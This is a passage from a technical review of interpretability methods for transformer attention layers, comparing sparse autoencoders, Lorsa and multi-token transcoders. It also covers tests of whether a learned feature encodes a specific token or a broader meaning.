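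Llama also has units that behave like the pet feature in GELU-2L. They attend from every later token in a passage back to keywords on one theme, such as the presidency, alcohol addiction, medication instructions or terms of service. He and colleagues hypothesize that these units keep the topic available and bias later predictions toward suitable words.

He and colleagues compared the units with autoencoder features by having GPT-4o write an explanation from eight passages where a unit or feature was most active. GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict behaviour on four other strong passages and four random ones. Each comparison used 100 units and 100 features, and each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M had one comparison for activations and one for contributions from source positions. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons and lower in 3, and the other 15 were ties.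 One or two significant differences would arise by chance in 24 tests, so the methods are about equally interpretable. Any predictable pattern can score well, so the score doesn't measure whether either method finds more token features.

### Multi-token transcoders

Anthropic's interpretability team tried something close to Lorsa, a wide attention layer meant to mimic the model's original one, but had trouble training it. In April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described a simpler design in *Progress on Attention* that keeps the model's own attention patterns, and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

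Their multi-token transcoder has an encoder at the source, which computes an activation $f_k(x_j)$ for each feature $k$ at each position $j$. It then moves that activation using a mixture of the attention patterns of the layer's heads, and a decoder writes the result at the destination:

$$\hat{o}_i = \sum_k d_k \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h \ell_{k,h}\, A^h_{ij}\Big) f_k(x_j)$$

The head loadings $\ell_{k,h}$ specify how much the feature uses each head, and they don't vary from text to text. The decomposition addresses two of the autoencoder's limits, because a researcher can look at a feature's activations at both the source and the destination and knows which heads it uses. It doesn't address the third, because it takes the attention patterns directly from the original model.

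Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000-feature transcoders on an 18-layer model. They found clear induction features that relied mainly on known induction heads, and several features often had nearly identical head loadings. Two features with the same loadings have the same attention pattern, so they must differ in what they move. We would expect this if one induction head copies many tokens and the transcoder gives each common token its own feature, although the team doesn't report how many of the features concern a single token. Other groups of features with similar loadings tracked the position in a clause, predicted delimiters or performed induction in code.

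The sizes of these groups followed a smooth power law, however many groups the clustering method was told to find. If attention consisted of fixed patterns such as "keep … in mind", which need to move only one piece of information, and general copying, which needs to move many, there should have been many small groups and a few large ones. Jermyn and colleagues suggest that some induction mechanisms move large amounts of information and others much less, with no natural boundary between them. That fits the range in Lorsa from single words to whole classes of words.

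### One feature, several heads and layers

To test whether features need several heads, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version of the transcoder that limited each feature to one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse, and more often attended between tokens with no apparent connection. The team called this a "moderate update" toward attention superposition, the idea that a layer spreads one behaviour across several heads, each of which also contributes to other behaviours.

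He and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by counting how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of each Lorsa unit. About half the units in Pythia-160M needed one head, a quarter needed two and the rest needed three or more. (Their main text says that only about 25% of units are spread over several heads. That matches the share that needed at least three.)

Splitting may continue across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained autoencoders on the heads' value vectors in layers 4 and 10, which they chose because the induction heads were clearest there. One autoencoder trained on both layers used about half as many active features as two separate ones to reach the same error. The team doesn't say what the shared features represent, so it's unclear how many concern tokens.

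*Progress on Attention* also reports that the features of attention-output autoencoders are "broadly interpretable" and include induction and succession features. Jermyn and colleagues used these features in attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a given prompt. The graphs became somewhat clearer, but less so than the team had hoped, because the new features were often easy to guess from the rest of the graph. The team generally prefers transcoders. The autoencoders' main advantage is convenience, since they train on one position at a time and don't need whole texts.

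### Matching by meaning, copying by token

None of this explains why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues' first attempt paired one query direction with one key direction per feature. Regardless of how many features they allowed, nearly all of the contribution came from about a thousand induction features. Some of these matched broader patterns than repeated tokens, such as surnames, syllables in words beginning with C or K, or words for directions. The method couldn't reproduce the attention patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features.

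The mathematics of QK circuits may explain this. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, trained toy models in which a head should attend whenever one feature is present at the destination and another at the source. The main components of the head's QK matrix lined up with those pairs of features. But a head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 such components, too few for each of 50,000 tokens to have its own. An induction head presumably compares tokens across many dimensions at once, so splitting that comparison into separate pairs would lose its generality. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, allow for this by splitting the query-key space into parts that can each have several dimensions.

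Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, took a different approach. They used autoencoders to describe the vectors at the source and destination as sums of features. If $q_m$ and $k_n$ are feature directions at the destination and source, and $a_m$ and $b_n$ are their strengths, then multiplying out gives

$$\text{score} = \sum_m \sum_n a_m b_n\; q_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, k_n + \text{terms for constants and errors}$$

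Each term is one pair of features' contribution to the score. Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". A simple induction head would attend to a position marked as following "Aunt". The heads that mattered for this completion attended to names in general, and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the feature for such names, only at "Sally" and only in the QK circuits of those heads, the model stopped copying and predicted common names for an aunt instead.

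With "Aunt Mary Sue" in place of "Aunt Sally", the model has to predict "Sue" after "Aunt Mary". Two matches contributed separately to the attention. A token-based match paired "Mary" at the destination with "the token after 'Mary'" at the source, and a match based on meaning paired a feature for the names of aunts and uncles with the same feature at the source.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied more heads in the same model with a tool for viewing them on ordinary text. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely, for instance across languages or between opposites. One head seems to match rhymes. At "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream", because a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matched one for a line break after an "ee" sound. It then copied the line break exactly as a literal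 induction head would, and Luger and colleagues attribute this head's loose matching entirely to QK.

The head's output is therefore lexical even though it attends based on sound, much like the head Olsson and colleagues found that matches lines by category.

Another head shows how the source token can mislead. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with an attention weight of 0.87. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, to 0.10. An earlier head had read "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written features for Zambia at the position of "a". The later head was responding to those features, so labelling its behaviour by the source token would have wrongly implied that it responded to the word "a".

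### Does the method create the token features?

Luger and colleagues also object that each feature in an attention-output autoencoder, a multi-token transcoder or Lorsa can write only one direction. A behaviour that writes many directions, such as copying any token by induction, must therefore split into many features. The researchers suggest that it might be better to understand such a behaviour as a single thing.

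This limits how strongly the "you" unit supports the claim that the model handles each token separately. The three methods treat attention differently but output the same way, so they don't provide independent evidence for that claim. A method that allowed features to write in many directions might represent all of induction with one feature.

But the objection doesn't make the token features meaningless. Limiting each feature to one direction forces copying to split across features, but not necessarily by token. It could have split by topic, spelling or word class, and the arithmetic units show that it sometimes splits by other properties. When it does split by token, the layer's outputs must fall into groups that depend on the source token. This supports the claim about what autoencoders find, but gives little evidence of how many separate mechanisms the model has.

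Luger and colleagues are also more cautious than earlier work about superposition across heads. They suspect it occurs but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They want to see a behaviour that becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together. The "you" unit wouldn't qualify, because heads 5.0 and 5.7 each look like an induction head on their own. Two heads that copy the same token could produce the unit without superposition.

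### Few dimensions and many tokens

Attention outputs also have a low effective rank, the measure that *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* connects with dead features. Let $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_r$ be the singular values of a large sample of outputs, which show how much the outputs vary in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

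In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output had an effective rank of about 2,523. If the output varied equally in every direction, its effective rank would be 4,096, the full number of dimensions. Keeping only the top 39% of directions recovered 99% of the loss, while the MLP output needed 95% of its directions for the same recovery. The output matrix $W_O$ contributes to this by shrinking some directions much more than others, which gives the final output a lower effective rank than the joined $z$ vectors.

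The share of dead features depended heavily on how many could be active at once. For dictionaries of 32,768 features in the same layer, the figures were:

| Features active at a time | Dead, attention output | Dead, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 80% | 46% |
| 64 | 55% | 8% |
| 128 | 26% | 0.1% |

To apply the remedy described earlier, the researchers started every feature inside the space that the data occupies, using the 768 directions in which the outputs vary most. With 50 features active at a time, this reduced the number of dead features from about 16,100 to 4. An older fix, an extra loss that trains dead features on the remaining error, left about 55.

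The number of live features nearly doubled, but the reconstruction error fell by only 5%. In a blind rating of 50 features from each version, 31 from the new dictionary and 30 from the old one had a clear pattern with at most two exceptions. The revived features seem about as interpretable as the others, but they add little to the reconstruction. The ratings didn't record whether a pattern concerned a token or a topic, so the share of lexical features could have risen or fallen.

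Geometry suggests that the layer as a whole has plenty of room for tens of thousands of token features despite its low effective rank, though this is an inference and not a published result. An autoencoder can separate directions that aren't perpendicular. Among 50,000 random directions in 2,500 dimensions, a typical direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 to its nearest neighbour, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

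A single head has only 64 dimensions, where the nearest of 50,000 random directions has a similarity of about 0.5. If a head copied "board" at strength 5, the feature for the nearest other token would receive about 2.5. The autoencoder can cancel this with a negative constant in its encoder, as long as the head copies one token at a time. Any remaining overlap would appear as weak, unrelated activations like those of the "board" feature in GELU-2L. Words with similar spellings or meanings probably lie closer together than random directions do.

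The arithmetic units suggest another way to save space. Two sets of 224 features could identify about 50,000 tokens if each token activated one feature from each set. Such a dictionary would describe exact copying with almost no token-specific features. The penalty on active features discourages this solution when the dictionary is large, but it might be the best one available when the dictionary is small.

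Researchers can look for token features in larger models using public collections of autoencoders, but the results may depend on the collection. Llama Scope trains on the attention output after $W_O$, while Gemma Scope, for Google's Gemma 2 models, trains on the joined $z$ vectors. If $W_O$ shrinks a token feature's direction, the feature could be easy to learn from $z$ but too weak to learn from the output. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* counts the dead features in Llama Scope but doesn't sort the live ones by what they respond to. For Lorsa, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now offers units from Qwen3-1.7B, which is about ten times the size of Pythia-160M. Researchers could search these for more units like the one for "you".

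## Testing whether a feature encodes a token or a meaning, 2025–2026

People usually search a public collection of features by label, and a language model writes most of those labels. In GPT-2 small, such labels described features for "16" and "Ty" as being about historical figures. Counting lexical features by label will probably find too few, and the usual quality scores don't reveal the error. Several groups have developed better tests, but they all worked with the residual stream, so their methods carry over to attention outputs more easily than their percentages do.

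### How a token feature gets a semantic label

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on the token "Stark" in passages about Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the fictional Tony Stark. Its automatic label begins "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". The feature can't encode authority, because it comes from layer 20 of a transformer whose weights are all random.

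A feature's top-activating passages that share a token often share a subject too, and the subject makes a more natural label. The labelling instructions can also favour the subject. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang and colleagues asked the labelling model for a topic, domain, style, intent or discourse function, and told it "Do not search for a trigger token". This instruction makes sense for features of a whole passage, but if a feature responds to one word, the label will describe the texts in which that word tends to appear.

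A second model then scores the label. In the "fuzzing" test that Heap and colleagues used, this model is given passages with some tokens marked and uses the label to predict whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The label's score is the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage higher than an incorrectly marked one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1.

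A label can score well on this test and still be too broad. Another feature from a mostly random model is active on "small" in all three of its top passages, and its label begins "adjectives describing size". A judge given this label would correctly accept marks on "small". The label also implies that "large" and "tiny" activate the feature, but the test would rarely check this because its incorrect marks fall on tokens of all kinds. Exposing the mistake would require a passage chosen to contain "tiny".

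### Random transformers as a baseline

Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first had the model's weights from before training. The second had random values in every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also replaced the trained model's token embeddings with random vectors, drawing a new one each time a token appeared.

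They scored 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had also found that automatic scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, so how well the scores distinguish trained from random versions depends on the model.

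The likely explanation is that random weights preserve token identity. If a vector is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives a sum of the same few directions after $W$ has mapped each one:

$$x = \sum_k a_k d_k \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = \sum_k a_k\,(W d_k)$$

An autoencoder can still find one direction per token in the result. The control removes this structure at the start, because "Stark" no longer has a direction of its own. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks can make their inputs look sparser. They did not determine which effect matters more in real transformers.

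To measure how token-specific each feature was, they took its top passages and calculated the share $p_t$ of its activation that fell on each token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and about 2.1 if it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but it was generally lower in the random models and didn't show the same increase. The trained models also had some features with both high entropy and a high interpretability score, while the random models had few. Features with both are the best candidates for semantic features, since a consistent label fits their activations on many different tokens.

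However, this entropy is calculated from the tokens where a feature is active. The "board" feature in GELU-2L is active on "mother", "black" or any other token that "board" followed earlier, so it could have high entropy and still be lexical. For attention outputs, the same calculation should use the source tokens, weighted by their DFA contributions to the feature. Even then, a feature with high entropy could encode a topic or a mixture of unrelated tokens.

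A random baseline might be more informative for induction features than for features of the current token. A random OV circuit still gives different tokens different value vectors, but a random QK circuit shouldn't systematically favour the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Features like "'board' is next by induction" should therefore disappear when the attention weights are random. Heap and colleagues didn't test this. They claim that high average scores aren't evidence that autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

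Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but froze the encoder or decoder at its random starting values, or kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders.

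Another experiment used artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. If attention outputs behave similarly, an autoencoder could reconstruct them fairly well and still lack features for most of the rarer tokens that a head copies.

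### Words that imitate reasoning

Reasoning models often write "wait" before they change course, so a feature for the word can look like a feature for reconsidering. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives a mathematical reason why an autoencoder might prefer the word. Suppose the vector for a piece of reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a cue such as "wait" and is always the same. The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between different ways of expressing the same reasoning, and it is spread randomly over $n$ other directions. If the dictionary has one feature for each direction, a sparsity penalty of weight $\lambda$ reduces every strength by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps a strength of $a - \lambda/2$. The expected share of the squared length of $b\,g$ that survives is at most

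$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

For example, let $a$ and $b$ both be 1, so that the cue and the rest are equally large on average, and let $\lambda$ be 0.2 and $n$ be 400. The cue falls only from 1 to 0.9, so the autoencoder keeps the word. The rest has a typical strength of 0.05 in each direction, below the cutoff of 0.1, so at most about 5% of it survives.

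The researchers present this argument as motivation rather than a description of real training. An autoencoder learns its directions during training, so it could preserve a meaning that always used the same direction as easily as it preserves a word. The argument still fits copying heads well, because a head that copies "board" writes nearly the same vector every time.

The experiments used residual-stream autoencoders for six open-weight models from the Gemma and Llama families. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, the researchers compared 1,000 texts containing written-out reasoning with 1,000 ordinary ones. They ranked features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. Earlier work had identified reasoning features in roughly the same way.

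They then found the tokens that most strongly activated each feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried single tokens, pairs, triples and tokens with the words that usually come before them. The figures below combine the 14 settings in the main part of the paper, each with 100 candidates:

| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's $d$ | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | At least 0.8 | 44% |
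| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

Across all 22 settings, 45% to 90% of the candidates showed at least a small effect. This range, often the headline figure, includes features that responded only weakly. In the 14 main settings, 23% to 66% showed a large effect. Each feature was also classified by whichever kind of insertion worked best, so it had several chances to respond.

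A feature that responds to inserted tokens isn't necessarily lexical. A semantic feature for danger should also respond to the word "danger", because the word carries the meaning. The insertion test shows that a few words are enough to activate a feature. Testing whether those particular words are necessary requires changing the wording.

The second stage changed the wording. For each of 248 candidate features on which insertion had a negligible effect, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature responded to, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that should activate the feature, which counted if the activation exceeded half the feature's maximum on the original reasoning texts. The second was a paraphrase of a strongly activating text that kept the reasoning, which counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to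 find three of each.

None of the 248 features passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", so they depended on wording even though they weren't tied to single tokens. The standard was strict. A handful of texts found by a language model's search could make a feature fail, so a feature that encoded reasoning imperfectly might have failed too.

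The researchers also limit their conclusion to individual features chosen by contrast. Some features may combine a cue with part of the reasoning, and a model may spread reasoning over many features. The paraphrase test and its thresholds transfer well to attention outputs, but the percentages don't, partly because the comparison used to pick candidates favours common reasoning phrases.

Steering is a poor substitute for these tests. Strengthening a feature for "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often, and the text that follows may then look more reflective even if the feature encodes nothing about reflection.

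### Taking out the current token

Dooms and Wilhelm's tokenized autoencoder has a lookup table for the current token, which keeps many token features out of the dictionary. Each entry in the table starts as the vector the model produces for that token when the input contains only a start marker and the token.

The same one-token texts provide a quick test for token features. In a public dictionary for the residual stream of layer 8 of GPT-2 small, 76% of features responded to at least one token on its own. In the tokenized dictionaries for that layer, fewer than 5% responded strongly to any single token. The tokenized autoencoders also reached the ordinary autoencoder's final quality 6 to 10 times faster. The table still helped in Pythia-1.4B, where replacing the layer-12 residual stream with its reconstruction raised the model's loss by 4.5% with the table and 7.6% without it. However, Dooms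 and Wilhelm trained those autoencoders only briefly.

The table covers only the current token, so the features must still encode copied tokens. The one-token test also misses copied tokens. An induction head has nothing to copy in a one-token text, so the "board" feature would be inactive and would appear unrelated to any token.

One of the first 25 features in the tokenized dictionary is active only when the current token has appeared earlier in the text, a pattern the table couldn't represent.

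A table for attention outputs would have to follow the attention weights. For head $h$, one could try

$$\hat{z}_{h,i} = \text{features} + \sum_j A_{h,ij}\,T_h(t_j)$$

This looks up every source token $t_j$ in a table $T_h$ and weights each entry by the attention the token receives. Dooms and Wilhelm didn't try this version. It would be useful even without any features, because the share of variance the table explains would measure how much of a head's output depends on source tokens alone. The result would partly depend on how sharp the attention is, because a mixture of many tokens is also a sum of table entries, even if the obvious way to interpret the mixture is as a topic.

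### Reading tokens from the weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* identifies the tokens connected with a feature without running any text. For residual-stream autoencoders, let $w_k$ be the encoder direction of feature $k$ and $d_k$ its decoder direction. Two products give a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{input scores} = W_E^\top w_k, \qquad \text{output scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(d_k)$$

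The input scores show which token embeddings would activate the feature, and the output scores show which tokens it makes more likely. A feature passed if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens.

By output scores, about 24% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers set the thresholds at the median for one layer. Looser thresholds raised both figures to about 50%, and stricter ones lowered them to about 10%. The pattern across layers was more stable. In both models, the share of features that passed was high in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again near the end.

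In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, many early features matched input tokens but almost none matched output tokens. In the last layer, more than half of the features matched output tokens. A test based only on predictions would therefore have missed most of the early token features.

The paper calls the features that pass "semantic", which is nearly the opposite of the word's meaning in work on lexical features. One of them, which raises "Ex", "ex" and "EX", is clearly lexical. Another raises "your" and its equivalents in several languages, and a third raises "freezer", "ice" and "cold". Those two may encode meanings, so the pass rate doesn't measure the share of features that are lexical either.

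Some features that match no token still affect attention. The researchers multiplied each decoder direction by the next layer's query and key matrices and used the results to simulate attention between features. Some features directed nearly all their attention to ten others, and some received a lot of attention from several others. Removing a feature of the first kind changed the relevant attention more than removing a comparable feature without this role, with a median ratio of at least 43 in each set of tests. For the second kind, the median ratios were between 9 and 37.

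A previous-token feature could easily be in this group. A feature that marks a token as following "Dave" is entirely lexical, but it matches no output token and hardly changes any logit. It can still cause an induction head to attend to that token. The simulation covers only the next layer, so it would also miss a feature that a previous-token head writes in layer 2 and an induction head reads in layer 5.

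The input scores need one more step for attention outputs, because the encoder reads $z$ vectors rather than the residual stream. An adapted score for source token $t$, feature $k$ and head $h$ would be

$$s_{k,h}(t) = w_{k,h}^\top\,W_V^{(h)}\,m_t$$

Here $w_{k,h}$ is the feature's encoder slice for that head, and $m_t$ is a typical residual-stream vector for the token. In GPT-2 small, the output of the first MLP would probably work better as $m_t$ than the embedding, as McDougall and colleagues found for head 10.7. If "Dave" scores far higher than every other token, the feature is a good candidate for a source-token feature, regardless of its output scores. The score assumes that the head attends to the token, so it can't be used to predict when the feature will be active in real text.

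### Counting concepts in a random sample

Most of these tests start from hand-picked features or measure meaning only indirectly. The census by Wang and colleagues avoids both problems. In that census, 17.2% of a random sample of features passed as concepts (95% confidence interval roughly 15% to 20%).

For each feature, the judge read ten strongly activating passages from different documents and chose one of three levels:

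| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0: no reusable rule | No pattern covers at least six passages |
| 1: surface rule | A rule about form alone explains at least eight |
| 2: concept | A meaning or function is the best explanation for at least six |

A feature passed only if it was at level 2 and no surface rule was enough to explain it. Surface rules included exact tokens, fixed phrases, names, punctuation and programming syntax. Level 1 is therefore broader than "lexical", but a count of features at that level would have been the closest estimate yet of the share of features that are lexical. Wang and colleagues report only how many features passed, and do not separate levels 0 and 1 among the failures.

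They also trained autoencoders on passages instead of tokens. One version, Mean-Chunk, averages the model's vectors over 32 to 512 tokens and then encodes the average. Concept features made up 34.8% of its features, about twice the share in the autoencoders trained on tokens. This fits the violin and cello example, where averaging over words favoured a topic feature. However, an attention head averages with unequal weights, and does so after the OV circuit has selected what to move.

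To test particular features, Wang and colleagues rewrote passages about five kinds of reasoning in two ways, either removing the familiar words but keeping the reasoning, or removing the reasoning but keeping familiar words. The chosen Mean-Chunk feature was active in 66% of the backtracking passages without the familiar words, while the features from both token-level dictionaries were active in less than 5%.

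The comparison put the token-level features at a disadvantage because the rewrites removed or kept the words on which those features had been active, with no equivalent test for Mean-Chunk. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that useful search results often lack such words. The results also depended on scoring choices. When they averaged the token-level activations over passages and reset the detection threshold, the BatchTopK feature found 31 percentage points fewer of the original backtracking passages but rejected 24 points more of the passages that had the words without backtracking. The pair of rewrites is still a good design for attention outputs, provided the removed words come from the source positions.

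### A test for one attention-output feature

These methods can be combined into a test for a single feature. Take the "board" feature from GELU-2L and the teacher's sentence, and suppose that the vocabulary splits "blackboard" and "surfboard" before "board". Five explanations could account for activity at the second "black":

- **Induction:** "board" followed an earlier copy of the current token
- **Earlier word:** "board" appeared somewhere earlier
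- **Concept:** something to write on followed an earlier copy of the current token
- **Topic:** the text is about a classroom
- **Current token:** the current token is "black"

The first two describe source-token features. The next table gives the result that each explanation predicts at the last word of the text:

| Change | Text | Induction | Earlier word | Concept | Topic | Current token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
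| None | "The teacher wiped the blackboard and went to fetch the other black" | Active | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| Use a synonym at the source | "The teacher wiped the black slate and went to fetch the other black" | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Active | Active |
| Keep the token, change the topic | "The lifeguard waxed the surfboard and went back to the surf" | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
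| Use a first occurrence | "The lifeguard painted the railing black" | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Move the source | "The teacher moved the surfboard, wiped the black slate and went to fetch the other black" | Inactive | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| Keep only the topic | "The pupils put away their chalk and opened their books" | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

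No two columns are the same, so clear results would leave only one of the five. The synonym separates tokens from meanings, and moving "board" separates induction from simpler copying. A real test would need many texts of each kind instead of one sentence per row. It could borrow the thresholds from the reasoning study, which count a feature as active above half of its maximum and inactive below 5% of it. Results in between would count as mixed.

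A translation such as the German "Tafel" would be a stronger test than "slate", because it shares the meaning without being an English word. The test would suit a large multilingual model better than GELU-2L, because even a concept feature would stay inactive if the model hasn't learned the foreign word.

The synonyms also need to be varied, because the pet feature might respond to a long list of words instead of a topic, and a "writing surface" feature might respond to "slate" for the same reason. This is less likely if the feature also responds to rare synonyms that don't appear in its top passages. The words around the source token need testing too, since the positional features in the IOI task depended on "and" but not on the names.

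DFA comes last. On the unchanged text, it should attribute the activation mainly to "board" under the first three explanations. It should attribute much of the activation to words like "teacher" and "wiped" under the topic explanation, and most of it to a position that contains "black" for a current-token feature. DFA can't separate the induction and concept explanations on this text because both predict the same source.

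It can, however, show why a feature switches off when "slate" replaces its synonym "board". If the head still attends to "slate" but the value vector there matches the feature poorly, the feature depends on what distinguishes "board" from "slate". If the head no longer attends there, the result shows little about the feature's content.

In that case, one can keep the original attention weight and replace only the value vector, as in the experiment that substituted names in copying heads. For head $h$ and source position $j$, the feature's activation before ReLU changes by

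$$\Delta p_k = A_{hj}\,w_{k,h}^\top\big(v_{h,\text{slate}} - v_{h,\text{board}}\big)$$

Suppose the attention weight is 0.9, and the match with the feature is 10 for "board" and 2 for "slate". Replacing "board" with "slate" lowers the contribution from 9 to 1.8, even though attention hasn't changed. A concept feature should match the two words almost equally, so its contribution should fall very little.

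Kissane and colleagues' results already cover part of this test. When "motherboard" was changed to "chalkboard", the feature switched off although "board" was still in the text, which counts against the earlier-word explanation. The feature is also active on "mother", so it isn't simply a feature for "black". The DFA results suggest that a synonym would not activate it. However, they don't directly test the concept explanation, because they come from ordinary text, where "slate" rarely follows a repeated token.

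The answer could also differ between dictionaries. One feature in Dooms and Wilhelm's tokenized dictionary responds to "board", "Commission" and "Council", which suggests that it represents a group of people who run something. If an attention-output dictionary contained a similar feature, it might respond after both "school board" and "school council", and a label mentioning only "board" would be too narrow.
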